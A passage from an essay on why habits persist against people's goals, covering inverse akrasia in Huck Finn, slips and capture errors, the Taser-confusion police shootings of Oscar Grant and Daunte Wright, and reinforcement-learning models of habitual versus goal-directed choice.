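In Arpaly's reading of Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, unlike in the cases so far, the routine seems more worth following than the agent's considered goals. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape slavery, but he believes, like everyone around him, that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He looks for a loophole, fails to find one and resolves to turn Jim in. When the opportunity comes, he cannot do it, and he despises himself for being weak.

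Arpaly calls this *inverse akrasia*. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement. In the inverse kind, the act is right and the judgement is wrong, which is the opposite of the case of the liberal who crosses the road. Jonathan Bennett had earlier read Huck as merely soft-hearted, doing the right thing by accident. Arpaly replies that Huck has been taking in evidence about Jim throughout their time together. Jim shares his language, knowledge and superstitions, and Huck even finds himself apologising to him, which was unthinkable in a society that treated Black people as less than human. Huck has come to see Jim as a person without ever reflecting on it, and so he can't betray him.

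Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in is closer to a habit than a script, since it has no fixed sequence of steps and he built it by treating Jim as a friend day after day. Because Huck already cares about his friends, it is relevant to his goals that Jim is as fully a person as he is. With that fact clearly in mind, he might put Jim's freedom first, and his reluctance would no longer conflict with his goals. But he might still think, as he was taught, that property rights outweigh friendship. His reluctance would then conflict with what he puts first, and it would still be the better guide. A conflict therefore doesn't by itself show that the routine is at fault, because the goal may be what needs correcting.

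*Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) disputes this account of Huck, arguing that his case may be one of moral incapacity rather than inverse akrasia. In response to doubts about the novel, Arpaly says that Huck's act would deserve credit if his motives were as she describes, whatever Twain intended. Her later examples are more ordinary. In one, Ted believes that drinking is immoral but buys a drink for a friend in crisis because he can see that it will help her to talk.

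### The case for reflective endorsement

Philosophers who favour reflective endorsement could accept that Huck did the right thing but deny that the act was fully his own. Frankfurt holds that a person can be a bystander to desires that she does not want to act on. Velleman describes a man who picks a quarrel with a friend out of resentment he does not recognise. The resentment caused his words, but in an important sense he did not choose to end the friendship. On this view, Huck's priorities are the ones he endorses, and he endorsed turning Jim in. Although it was lucky for Jim, Huck's reluctance defeated his own goals.

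This reply preserves an important distinction between a person's passing impulses and her settled convictions. We often disown things we have said or done, like an offensive remark that slipped out, and it would be strange if every impulse had as much claim to be a person's goal as her convictions do. But it is hard to say what gives the convictions their authority. If a desire is mine because a second-order desire endorses it, Millgram asks, what makes the second-order desire mine? Bratman thinks the authority comes from the long-lasting policies that organise a person's life, while Velleman thinks it comes from the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which nobody could give up and still be an agent. Neither answer guarantees that the convictions are good. Huck's belief in Miss Watson's property rights, for example, was stable and made sense to him.

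Levy and Bayne also warn that disowning a response easily becomes self-deception. The woman who crosses the road might well insist that this is "not really her". Su, in *The Responsible Self in the Face of Situationist and Automaticity Challenges*, gives the example of Jack, who believes in politeness but is rude to his colleague Amy whenever he is under stress. Su follows the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who holds that a person's real self consists of what she cares about, consciously or not. On this view, Jack's rudeness expresses how much he cares about his deadlines, so the conflict is between two of his own goals.

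In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) similarly propose that praise and blame depend on how deep the motives behind an act are and how well they fit the rest of the agent's personality. This explains why we can credit Huck, and why a deep-seated prejudice counts against someone who sincerely rejects it. But it is less helpful to someone deciding what to do, since she can't easily measure the depth of her own motives.

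The disagreement bears on Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's advice to take direct control in such conflicts. Huck stopped to think and concluded that he should hand Jim over, and he would have done so if he had had more self-control.

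## Slips: doing the usual thing when something else was intended

In a slip, the intention is fine and only the execution fails. Huck Finn's failure to turn Jim in was different, because his resolution was wrong and it was lucky that he didn't carry it out. One afternoon in the early 1970s, the psychologist James Reason was making tea when his cat came in demanding food. He opened a tin and flicked a large spoonful of cat food into the teapot. Reason later remarked in *From little slips to big disasters* that the mistake was not random. Sticky cat food needs a flick to come off the spoon, and the teapot, like the cat's dish, was a container.

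Reason distinguishes slips from *mistakes*, in which people do what they planned but the plan is inadequate. For example, a doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic may diagnose flu and miss meningitis. Thinking harder about the plan might prevent the doctor's mistake, but it would not have prevented Reason's slip with the teapot, because he already knew what belonged in it.

### How a slip happens

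Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, explains the process with an example in which he is driving home from his university and means to stop at the fish shop on the way. His intention activates a set of *schemas*, stored units of knowledge that can direct movement. They cover tasks such as braking, keeping to a speed and following the route, and each one runs when the right conditions arise. A practised driver only has to choose the goal because the schemas handle the rest, so he can talk to a passenger while driving.

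The fish shop is just off his usual route, so he needs an extra schema for the turn, and it must be active when he reaches it. If he is absorbed in the conversation, the schema may have faded by then. The road still matches the conditions for his usual drive, so he continues home without the fish.

An intention like "stop at the fish shop" leaves most details open. Normally a person fills them in correctly by paying a little attention at the points where a familiar sequence could branch. If her attention is elsewhere at such a point, or she has no time, she follows the most practised routine. Reason calls this *under-specification*. When something needed for correct performance is missing, people default to a frequent, familiar response that has been useful in that context.

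He finds the same pattern in memory. More than 90% of his British audiences attributed "The lamps are going out all over Europe" to Winston Churchill, though the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, said it in 1914. Churchill is a sensible guess for a British statesman speaking just before a catastrophe, and such guesses are usually right.

Norman and Reason differ slightly on what attention does at the branching point. In Norman's example, the driver fails to keep the new instruction active. Reason thinks attention also has to hold back familiar routines that the surroundings have activated, and that absent-minded slips usually happen because this restraint fails.

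### Kinds of slip

Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and sorted them by the stage at which the action went wrong.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | The person misreads the situation or specifies the act too loosely | Throwing a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket |
| Activating schemas | An unwanted routine becomes active, or the intended one fades | Counting photocopies "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" after playing cards |
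| Triggering schemas | An active schema runs at the wrong moment or not at all | A runner who is counting his steps answers "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" |

The woman who drove to her old house made what Norman calls a *capture error*, which belongs to the middle row. He sums it up as "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." Norman acknowledges that these categories overlap. The shirt, for instance, ended up in a container shaped like the laundry basket, but habit may also have contributed. Most slips have several causes, so the classification depends on his theory of action as well as on the incidents.

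Reason's categories are closer to what an observer would see. Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, lists four from Reason's 1984 work: using the wrong object, leaving out a step, repeating a step, and *habit intrusion*, in which a familiar routine replaces the intended one. Reason also called habit intrusion a *double-capture slip* because something else captures the person's attention and then a habit captures the action.

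By 1990 Reason was grouping slips by whether people had paid too little attention or too much. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a set of course materials from the University of New Mexico, summarizes his scheme and lists most types under inattention. But omissions and repetitions can also come from a badly timed check. Someone who stops halfway through making tea to check which step she has reached may get it wrong, and then add the tea twice or not at all. Reason calls this the "nosy supervisor" syndrome. Conscious control can therefore cause or prevent a slip, depending on when the person exercises it.

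### What the diaries show

Between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, Reason and his colleague Klara Mycielska asked people to keep diaries of their absent-minded actions. Most of the slips happened in familiar places such as kitchens and offices, during tasks the diarists rated as frequent, recent and largely automatic. About 40% were habit intrusions, by far the largest category. In one case that Norman quotes, a man on his way to get his car out stopped on the back porch to put on his Wellington boots and gardening jacket. The intruding routine was usually one the person had done often and recently, and it shared places, movements or objects with the intended one.

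The 40% is a share of the slips that people noticed and wrote down. People notice a slip only if they see a discrepancy between what they meant to do and what they did. One of Norman's informants poured orange juice into her coffee mug, drank it, and realised her mistake only when she later wanted coffee. Forgotten steps leave even less to notice, and in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* Reason names omissions as the most frequent type of error overall. *Detection of Everyday Errors*, which draws on a diary collection of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, states that psychologists had largely ignored how people discover their own errors.

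Questionnaires suggest that some people are more prone to slips than others. Respondents' spouses agree with their self-assessments, and the differences last for at least 16 months. Slips also seem to be more common among the young, perhaps because older people rely more on lists and calendars. But even careful people slip, and Reason came to think that whether a situation provokes errors matters more than how error-prone the person is.

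Slips are harder to produce in a laboratory, where people concentrate on the task. In *Inducing Slips of Action*, Clark taught 30 students a sequence of hand movements cued by arrows, then altered parts of it. The students made many slips, mostly when the required movement had changed rather than the position of the arrow. The result fits the diaries, although a sequence learned in a laboratory is a weak substitute for years of driving the same road.

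### The shooting of Oscar Grant

The slip that philosophers have examined most closely is a killing. The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Johannes Mehserle* (2012) sets out the evidence in detail, drawing on witnesses and passengers' phone videos.

Shortly after 2 a.m. on 1 January 2009, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) police officers responded to a report of a fight on a train at Fruitvale station in Oakland. Officer Anthony Pirone detained 22-year-old Oscar Grant and several of his friends on the platform. Pirone struck Grant, forced him to his knees and shouted a racial slur in his face. Another officer, Johannes Mehserle, arrived at 2:08 and pointed his Taser, an electric stun weapon, at the detained men.

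Pirone then ordered Grant's arrest. Grant ended up on his stomach with Pirone's knees on his neck, saying that he could not breathe and that he surrendered. Mehserle pulled at Grant's right arm, which was apparently trapped under his body. He told Pirone that he couldn't get Grant's hands and was going to tase him, and he told Pirone to get back. A video shows Mehserle tugging at his handgun three times without freeing it. On the fourth try it came out, and he stood up and fired one bullet into Grant's back. Less than three minutes had passed since Mehserle reached the platform. Grant, who was unarmed, died a few hours later.

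Mehserle is right-handed. He wore the handgun on his right side, in a holster that needed two separate movements to release it, and the Taser on his left, angled so that he could draw it across his body. The gun was black and weighed more than three times as much as the Taser, which was bright yellow and had a safety switch and a red laser sight. Despite these differences, he used his right hand to draw either weapon.

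He had practised far more with his handgun than with a Taser. His Taser training lasted six and a half hours, according to the court record (Amaya, discussed below, says ten), and included 10 to 15 practice draws. BART did not issue officers with their own Tasers, so he could not practise at home. His defence said he had rehearsed with the handgun for many hours. Police Magazine reports that he had practised drawing it since leaving the academy two years earlier, and had drawn a Taser only three times on duty. William Lewinski, a retired professor who testified for the defence, said that a movement takes 500 to 3,000 repetitions to become automatic, and that an officer under stress may fall back on it without noticing which weapon he is holding.

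The prosecutor argued that Mehserle had fired in anger. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-BART officer guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, he told jurors that when a trained officer takes out a gun and fires it, "they intend to shoot". He stressed how different the weapons looked and felt. He pointed out that the defence had found only six cases of officers confusing the two, out of hundreds of thousands of Taser uses. In all six, the officer wore the Taser on the same side as the gun, and the prosecutor said the mistake had never happened with the weapons on opposite sides. After the verdict, the defence learned of two such cases, in Arizona in 2004 and Kentucky in 2008. The judge refused a new trial, partly because he thought the jury had already accepted that Mehserle confused the weapons.

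In July 2010 the jury acquitted Mehserle of murder and voluntary manslaughter but convicted him of involuntary manslaughter, which requires criminal negligence. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison and he served about one, KQED reported when the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. The appeal judges thought jurors could reasonably conclude that Grant was no threat, that Mehserle had no need to use even a Taser, and that a careful person would have noticed the gun's weight, its colour and the difficulty of drawing it.

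There is good evidence that this was a slip. Mehserle said he would use his Taser, moved back to the distance at which it works, and fired once, although police train to fire a handgun two or three times. Several witnesses said that he looked surprised and dumbfounded afterwards, and one heard him exclaim that he had shot Grant. But he did not mention confusing his weapons in several conversations on the platform, and he told Pirone shortly after the shooting that he thought Grant had been going for a gun. That remark is not conclusive, because he later testified that he meant to use the Taser for the same reason.

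Two details don't fit well with the theory that a well-drilled routine simply took over. Mehserle had drawn his Taser twice on the platform a few minutes earlier, which should have made him more likely to reach for it again, despite his long practice with the gun. He also failed to release the gun's holster at the first attempt, which an automatic draw should have done. Perhaps he was combining the two actions, reaching for the gun while still preparing to use the Taser. Norman's collection includes such blends, but nobody can now establish whether this was one.

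### Daunte Wright and "slip and capture"

On 11 April 2021, Kim Potter, a police officer with 26 years' experience, shot and killed Daunte Wright, 20, during a traffic stop in Brooklyn Center, Minnesota. Wright had pulled away while being arrested and got back into his car. Potter shouted "Taser" three times and fired her handgun once. Her body camera recorded her saying immediately afterwards that she had grabbed the wrong gun. That December a jury convicted her of first- and second-degree manslaughter, and a judge later sentenced her to two years.

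Both cases drew attention to a theory that Lewinski calls "slip and capture". It holds that when an officer under stress intends one action, the action can "slip" and a stronger response "captures" it. The psychologist Laurence Miller gave a similar explanation in Potter's defence. The prosecutor Erin Eldridge replied that the shooting was nothing like putting the wrong date on a cheque. Geoffrey Alpert, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told the Associated Press in 2021 that there was no science behind the theory and that nobody knew whether it was accurate.

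Alpert's criticism is too sweeping if he means capture errors in general, which appear in every large collection of slips. It is stronger against the use of capture errors to explain police shootings. The diarists slipped mostly in calm and familiar surroundings while thinking about something else, so we can't learn from their reports how often acute stress leads an officer to draw the wrong weapon, or whether 500 repetitions are enough to make that likely. Unequal practice also cannot be the whole explanation, because many officers have practised far more with guns than with Tasers and very few have confused them.

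The theory is also consistent with the error being rare, because a slip needs a strong routine, a similar intended action and a lapse of attention at the same moment, and most arrests will not combine all three. An expert can explain how such a slip could happen, but this does not show that one did happen in a particular case. The evidence for that has to come from the officer's behaviour, such as Potter's shouted warning and what she said afterwards. Whether a slip should reduce an officer's legal or moral responsibility is a separate question.

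### Amaya's argument

Many philosophers hold that when people act on an intention, their beliefs about how to achieve it guide what they do. Amaya, in *Out of Habit*, calls this the principle of *doxastic guidance* and argues that slips are exceptions to it. Mehserle intended to subdue Grant with the Taser, and he knew that the Taser was on his left. In Amaya's view, a habit connected Mehserle's intention to the movement of his hand. A habit, in this sense, is a disposition, built by rehearsal, to carry out an intention in a way that worked before.

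Amaya contrasts slips with two other police errors. In 2009 a Chicago officer might have used his Taser on a man because he mistook a diabetic seizure for an attack, which would be an error of judgement. In 2010 a Honolulu officer might have lost his temper and shocked a suspect for 30 seconds when the rule was five, which would be a failure of self-restraint. Neither would be a slip, because each officer did what he meant to do. In *The Argument from Slips*, Amaya describes a slip as a sign of misplaced competence. The action is usually skilful, and would have been correct if the person had intended something slightly different.

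One might object that a slip is not intentional at all. On Donald Davidson's view, someone who acts with an intention must be doing something intentional under some description. A naval officer who sinks the *Bismarck* believing that it is the *Tirpitz* intentionally sinks the ship in front of him. But it is hard to find such a description for a slip. Mehserle did not intentionally shoot Grant, and "subduing Grant" is too general to pick out the error. Amaya therefore describes the error piece by piece. Mehserle drew the weapon from his right holster, held it in both hands and pulled the trigger, and Amaya thinks he did each of these things intentionally.

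This is more convincing for the trigger than for the holster. Mehserle testified that he did not notice himself tugging at the gun. If he was unaware of which holster he was using, it is doubtful that he meant to use the right-hand one. Amaya can reply that Mehserle was aware enough to stop if the question had occurred to him, but that is a weaker kind of awareness than we normally expect of an intentional act.

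Others might say that the intention caused the movement in the wrong way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to let go of the rope holding his partner. The thought makes him so nervous that he loosens his grip by accident. His intention causes the fall, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant* cause. Amaya answers that Mehserle's intention did shape what he did. He reached for a weapon rather than his wallet or car keys, and he stepped back and fired once, as one would with a Taser. If he had intended something else, he would have moved differently, whereas the climber's hand would have slipped in the same way whatever he had planned to do with the rope next.

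### The Stroop comparison

A related objection is that the habit merely interfered with Mehserle's agency. The standard laboratory example of such interference is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink. If the word "blue" appears in red ink, they are slow to say "red" and sometimes say "blue" instead, because reading is automatic. Norman counts these errors as slips triggered by something in the environment.

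Amaya thinks the comparison with the Stroop task fails. People doing that task are trying to name the ink color while the word interferes, but Amaya sees no sign that Mehserle was trying to reach for his left side as he drew the gun. Knowing about the interference also doesn't make the Stroop task easy, whereas noticing a slip in time is usually enough to prevent it. Finally, seeing a word makes people start reading it whatever they intend, but the habit behind a slip operates when a person forms an intention of the kind it has served before. Mehserle's training had connected drawing the gun with the aim of subduing a suspect.

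Amaya's point about awareness is the strongest of these. The woman who drove to her old house could easily have turned round once she remembered the flat, while a person doing the Stroop task has to struggle with every word. His claim that Mehserle made no competing attempt is weaker, because he bases it on how deft and effortless Mehserle's movements were, and the video of Mehserle tugging three times at the holster suggests they were not.

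### A hidden false belief?

The most natural defence of doxastic guidance is that Mehserle briefly and falsely believed his Taser was on his right. Amaya replies that beliefs have wide effects because people combine them with other things they know. If Mehserle had believed this and had wanted to shoot Grant, he would have reached to his left for the gun. Slips don't produce new behaviour like this. They nearly always replace the intended action with one the person has rehearsed more often, and they leave the rest of the person's behaviour unaffected.

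A defender might reply that a belief can also be compartmentalised, so that it operates only in a narrow context. Amaya grants this, but says that people tend to revise an isolated belief once they see conflicting evidence. A habit depends on past rehearsal, so learning that a routine is now inappropriate does not remove the tendency to follow it. The Los Angeles Times' *Taser trainer testifies in Oakland BART slaying trial* reports that Mehserle's instructor had warned him about confusing the weapons. The warning would have corrected a false belief, but it did not prevent the shooting.

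Amaya adds that people who cling to a false belief often make excuses for it, whereas people who slip recognise the error at once. He says that Mehserle did not try to justify using his gun. The court record gives Amaya less support on this point, given what Mehserle told Pirone about Grant going for a gun.

It also seems likely that, by the time he fired, Mehserle falsely believed he was holding the Taser. Amaya considers it unnecessary to attribute this belief to him, but it is hard to see what else he could have thought he was aiming. Still, the belief would explain only why he pulled the trigger. He acquired it by drawing the wrong weapon, so it cannot explain why his hand went to the right. Amaya's argument still holds for the reach, the part of the slip most important to it.

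Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that habits cannot make an action rational because, unlike beliefs, they have no content. Amaya answers that a habit works like a default rule in reasoning. A person who usually carries out a certain kind of intention in a certain way has some reason to do so again, unless a consideration against it comes to mind. The rule is sensible for people with limited time and attention, but it fails when circumstances have changed and the person doesn't think of the change. Amaya insists that this account makes the action intelligible but does not excuse it.

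### Motor control and attention

Mylopoulos agrees that slips follow the content of the person's intention, but she thinks a disposition to repeat what worked before does not explain how. Her explanation starts from *motor schemas*, stored representations of the general form of a movement. The schema for reaching and grasping specifies the order of the steps but not the distance, force or object, which the person has to fill in each time.

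She distinguishes two roles of attention. *Selective attention* picks out the object and so fills in the open details. If it selects the orange juice instead of the milk next to it, a person may pour juice on their cereal even though the pouring movement is correct. *Sustained attention* keeps the intended schema active until the task is finished. When it lapses, a person may skip a step, repeat one or switch to a more familiar routine, as when someone goes to the sink to wash a dish and washes their hands instead.

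To support the second part, Mylopoulos cites a 1999 experiment by Tom Manly and colleagues. Participants watched a series of digits and pressed a key for every one except 3. Those who reported more slips in everyday life did worse than those who reported fewer. But when the researchers made the task less demanding of sustained attention, for instance by shortening the gaps between the 3s, the two groups no longer differed, even though everyone still had to hold back the habitual key press. Mylopoulos infers that losing track of the current task explains habit intrusions better than a failure to suppress the habit. This favours Norman's account of the missed turn over Reason's emphasis on restraint. However, participants learned the key press in minutes, and an old habit may be harder to suppress.

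Her theory is compatible with much of Amaya's, since habits could consist of motor schemas. It also distinguishes slips from the "yips", in which an expert golfer's wrist jerks during an easy putt. One influential theory is that the yips come from anxious attention to the stroke, much like the attention that made the experts in Beilock's study play worse. A person about to slip needs to attend more to what she is trying to do, rather than to how her hand moves.

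### Training a routine and then changing the situation

Amaya also points to how Mehserle acquired his routine. When officers carried only one weapon, reaching for the right hip was an approved way to subdue an aggressive suspect, and it could save an officer's life. Then BART introduced a second weapon for some of the same situations, which made it unsafe to follow the old routine without thinking.

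The way BART introduced the Taser made this worse. Officers could not bring their guns to Taser training, so they never practised choosing between the two. According to Amaya, they received a random belt at the start of each shift. Some belts held the weapons on opposite sides, and others held both on the same side, with the Taser set up for the weaker hand. Officers who had to draw the Taser differently from one shift to the next could hardly develop a habit strong enough to compete with their habit of drawing the gun.

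At sentencing, the trial judge said that BART had set Mehserle up for failure with inadequate Taser training, but the Court of Appeal replied that he had received the standard training. Both could be right, since a department can meet the industry's standard and still leave its officers with a much stronger habit of drawing one weapon than the other.

After Grant's death, BART temporarily suspended the use of Tasers, then required officers to carry them on the weaker side and draw them with the weaker hand. Potter's Taser was set up the same way, but she still drew her gun with her right hand. Amaya thinks retraining and physical barriers prevent slips better than reminders do. But moving the Taser to the other hip does little to weaken an officer's habit of reaching for the gun unless she also practises the new draw.

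## Why a habit can persist after the goal has changed

If the shooting of Oscar Grant was a slip, Mehserle's habit of reaching for his gun persisted even though he knew where his weapons were. *Reinforcement learning*, the computational theory of how agents learn from rewards which actions to take, offers one explanation. It describes two ways of choosing an action, and only one of them uses what the agent knows about the action's result.

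### Planning and stored values

A *model-based* agent, or planner, has a model of what each action leads to and what each result is worth now. It works forward through the possible sequences of actions and compares where they end. If an action could have several results, the planner multiplies the worth of each by its probability and adds the products. It repeats this for every choice, so its decision can change as soon as the worth of a result changes. But the work grows quickly as the sequences get longer. A driver with three options at each of ten junctions would have 59,049 routes to compare.

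A *model-free* agent keeps a single number for each action in each situation, its stored value, and favours the action with the highest number. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this caching. Looking up a number is fast, but the number contains no information about what the reward was. The agent adjusts it after each attempt:

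V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the stored value, r is the reward the agent has just received, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the *prediction error*. Many neuroscientists think bursts of dopamine signal this error. If α is 0.1, each new reward moves V a tenth of the way towards r.

### Fifty good breakfasts

Suppose a man orders a bacon sandwich at the same café every morning. Each sandwich is worth 10 to him, α is 0.1, and the stored value starts at 0. It rises to 1 after the first breakfast, 1.9 after the second and about 9.95 after the fiftieth. Then his doctor tells him he has become allergic to pork. A sandwich will now make him ill, so it is worth −5. The café also sells porridge, which is worth 2.

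If he plans, he compares −5 with 2 and orders porridge that morning. If he acts on stored values, he compares 9.95 with 2 and orders the sandwich, because stored values change only when he receives a reward, and the doctor's news is not a reward. The sandwich makes him ill, and its stored value falls to 8.45. After seven bad breakfasts it is still 2.15, and only after the eighth, at 1.43, is it below the value of porridge. He loses 40 points over those eight breakfasts, while porridge would have earned him 16.

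He would learn faster with a higher learning rate, α. At 0.5, two bad sandwiches would be enough. But even at the maximum of 1, he has to eat one bad sandwich before the value changes. If his allergy is so severe that the first one kills him, raising α doesn't help.

The example also assumes that the bad result produces a low reward in the learning rule. If the man had become a vegetarian instead, the sandwich would taste as good as ever. Unless he felt guilty while eating it, r might stay close to 10 and the stored value would hardly fall. The same problem applies to the woman who crosses the road to avoid a stranger, because she gets home safely each time.

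Routines with several steps can take longer to unlearn. The method that Daw and colleagues describe updates the value of an early action using the stored value of the next step instead of the final result. Suppose the woman who moved house makes two turns, one at the junction and one into her old street, and both have the same numbers as in the sandwich example. The value of the last turn falls below 2 after eight wasted trips, but the value of the turn at the junction doesn't fall below 2 until after eighteen.

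Most people would not make eighteen wasted trips, or even two, because they can also plan. The woman knew her new address and could have worked out the right turn in a second, so we still need to explain why she didn't.

### Which system takes charge

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain can estimate an action's value by planning ahead or by using stored values, and that it relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Planning makes good use of limited experience, because new information about one step immediately affects the estimates for all the others. But each step planned ahead adds some error, which practice does not remove. Stored values are less reliable at first but improve with experience, and after long practice they can become more reliable than planning, at least for actions several steps away from the reward.

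In experiments, rats with moderate training press a lever less once the food it delivers has been devalued. After long training with one lever and one food, they keep pressing. But rats trained on two actions that earn different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Daw and colleagues explain that these rats have spread their experience over more actions, so each stored value rests on less evidence.

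On this theory, both systems pursue the same rewards and the stored value is often the better estimate, so a habit is not an irrational impulse that interferes with reason. The stored value is wrong for the man in the café because his fifty breakfasts all came before the allergy. Those breakfasts were consistently rewarding, so the stored value has low uncertainty, and the doctor's news doesn't raise it. Daw and colleagues' model keeps the uncertainty above zero by allowing for values to change over time, but this general allowance doesn't reflect the change in the value of this particular breakfast.

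Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, base the choice between habit and planning on time instead. Planning takes time that an agent could spend collecting rewards, so they propose that it plans only when the expected benefit exceeds the reward it would miss. A broader version of this rule applies to attention.

The benefit is what the agent expects to gain from learning an action's true value. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition* defines the gain for the action that currently looks best as the amount by which its true value falls short of the second-best action's value. If it does not fall short, the agent would make the same choice anyway and gains nothing. The agent averages this gain over all the values it considers possible.

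Suppose that after ten breakfasts the man's stored value for the sandwich is 6.5, with a standard deviation of 4. There is about a 13% chance that the sandwich is really worse than porridge, and finding out would gain him about 0.26 points on average. If he usually earns one point a minute, ten seconds of thinking loses him 0.17 points, so he thinks. After fifty breakfasts the stored value is 9.95. If the standard deviation has shrunk to 1, the expected gain from thinking is practically zero, so he orders without thinking. This saves him 0.17 points, but he misses the 7 points he would have gained by remembering the allergy.

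He makes this error because he estimates the benefit of thinking from the habit's record. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Verbal instructions can change what the planning system knows, but they do not change the stored values or the signal to deliberate. A warning therefore helps only if something else makes the person think at the right moment.

In simulations, agents that had trained for 40 trials were still deliberating when the food lost its value, and they changed their behaviour at once. Agents that had trained for 240 trials carried on as before. They eventually changed too, partly because the test provided no food. This lowered their average reward, so they gave up less by taking time to deliberate. A person's harmful habit might last longer if everything else is going well, because the average reward stays high.

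Keramati and colleagues' theory also explains why practised choices are fast. Rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look from one path to the other, and they do this less after long training. In Daw and colleagues' earlier model, the planning system keeps calculating even when a stored value determines the choice, so practice should not shorten decisions. However, Keramati and colleagues assume for simplicity that the planner has perfect information, which is often false early in learning. The two theories also make different predictions about an animal that has long chosen between two different rewards and strongly prefers one. Keramati and colleagues predict that it will act out of habit, but they read the earlier model as predicting that it will keep planning. Nobody had tested this when they wrote.

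### Habits without values

Both theories treat a habit as a stored value. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, instead return to an older idea, that a cue can trigger a habit without any estimate of reward. In their model, a habit grows stronger each time the agent takes the action in a given situation, whether the result is good or bad. Planned actions strengthen it as much as habitual ones, so someone who sensibly chooses the same thing every day is also training a habit.

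A simple rule of this kind gives each action a habit strength H between 0 and 1. Each time the man orders the sandwich, its strength changes like this:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

Each time he orders something else, H falls by the fraction α. If α is again 0.1, H is 0.995 after fifty breakfasts. Because the reward r does not appear in the rule, the eight bad breakfasts that would have broken his habit under the stored-value rule raise H to 0.998.

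Under the repetition rule, he can weaken the sandwich habit only by eating something else. After seven mornings of porridge, the strength of the porridge habit is 0.52 and that of the sandwich habit is 0.48. Real habits probably change more slowly, but the direction of the change matters more here than its speed. The stored-value rule updates only the value of the action he takes. If he planned carefully and ate porridge for a year, the sandwich would still have a stored value of 9.95 on the first morning he was too distracted to plan. Under the repetition rule, that year would leave almost nothing of the sandwich habit. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) draws a similar contrast: if habits depended mainly on value, relearning the value of a result should be enough to change them.

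Bad results still affect what the agent does, because habit is only one influence on the choice. In the model, the agent combines the goal-directed value of each action with its habit strength. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, use a simple version of this to make simulated people behave more realistically:

U = wQ + (1 − w)H

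Q is the goal-directed value on a scale from 0 to 1, w is the weight of goal-directed control, and the agent takes the action with the highest U. If we rescale the café's values so that −5 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, porridge is worth 0.47. Suppose the man has never ordered it, so its habit strength is 0. When w is 0.8, porridge scores 0.37 and the sandwich 0.20, so he orders porridge. When w is 0.6, porridge scores 0.28 and the sandwich 0.40, so he orders the sandwich. If w stayed at 0.6, he would order the sandwich every morning, however ill it made him. Bao and colleagues reduce w when a simulated person is stressed, tired or preoccupied, so the man might order the sandwich on a busy morning even if he orders porridge on a quiet one.

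*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes a simulation in which the weight of goal-directed control changes with experience. At first, action A paid off half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, the researchers reversed the odds. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better, but the habit system favoured A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time. Meanwhile, the weight of goal-directed control, which had declined as the habit grew, began to rise again. In this model, disappointing results reduce the habit's influence without weakening the habit itself. Because this happens only after those results arrive, it gives the agent no extra protection against an irreversible mistake.

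Several recent studies support a learning process that does not depend on value. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people. Their learning was best explained by a fast process based on working memory and a slower, habit-like one, neither of which worked like a standard reinforcement learning rule. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) found that people formed stronger habits for responses they had made more often, and that this kind of habit was largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible mechanism in the brain, a dopamine signal that tracks the difference between the action an animal takes and the action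 predicted for that situation. Such a signal could strengthen the link between a situation and an action without any reward.

The gradual rule for V also has problems as an account of people. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found that models needed richer memories of the past to explain a large set of human choices, and they question the whole class of models that slowly update one reward estimate. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports that in another human dataset, the latest reward replaced the old value of the chosen action. That amounts to an α of 1, so one bad breakfast would be enough to fully update V for the man in the café. But these experiments use new tasks in which people can remember recent results, so they may reveal little about a route someone has driven for eight years. The evidence makes it doubtful that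 human habits are stored values, but it doesn't yet establish that repetition alone explains them.

### The objection that there is only one system

All these models have separate systems for habits and goals. Hommel and Wiers argue in *Towards a Unitary Approach to Human Action Control* that psychologists have never found a sound way to tell the two apart.

One proposed test of automaticity is whether an action occurs regardless of intention. Hommel and Wiers reply that supposedly automatic effects often depend on what a person is trying to do. For example, people usually respond faster when the correct key is on the same side as the stimulus, but this advantage disappears if they learn which key to press only after the stimulus has appeared. The psychologist Kurt Lewin similarly argued that someone who has pushed door handles down thousands of times can lift one simply by intending to.

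Another test is insensitivity to reward. Hommel and Wiers object that people act from many motives, and removing one in an experiment leaves the others in place. A smoker who has had enough nicotine may still light a cigarette because it fits his self-image or makes him part of a group. The man in the café might also enjoy chatting with the cook while the bacon fries. If so, −5 is the wrong number, and he may not be ignoring the value of his breakfast.

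They also reject irrationality as a test, because judgements about which risks are irrational often reflect the observer's values. They propose a single process instead of two systems. This process represents actions by their perceptible effects and selects the actions that match the person's current criteria. It can vary in style, for example by favouring persistence or flexibility.

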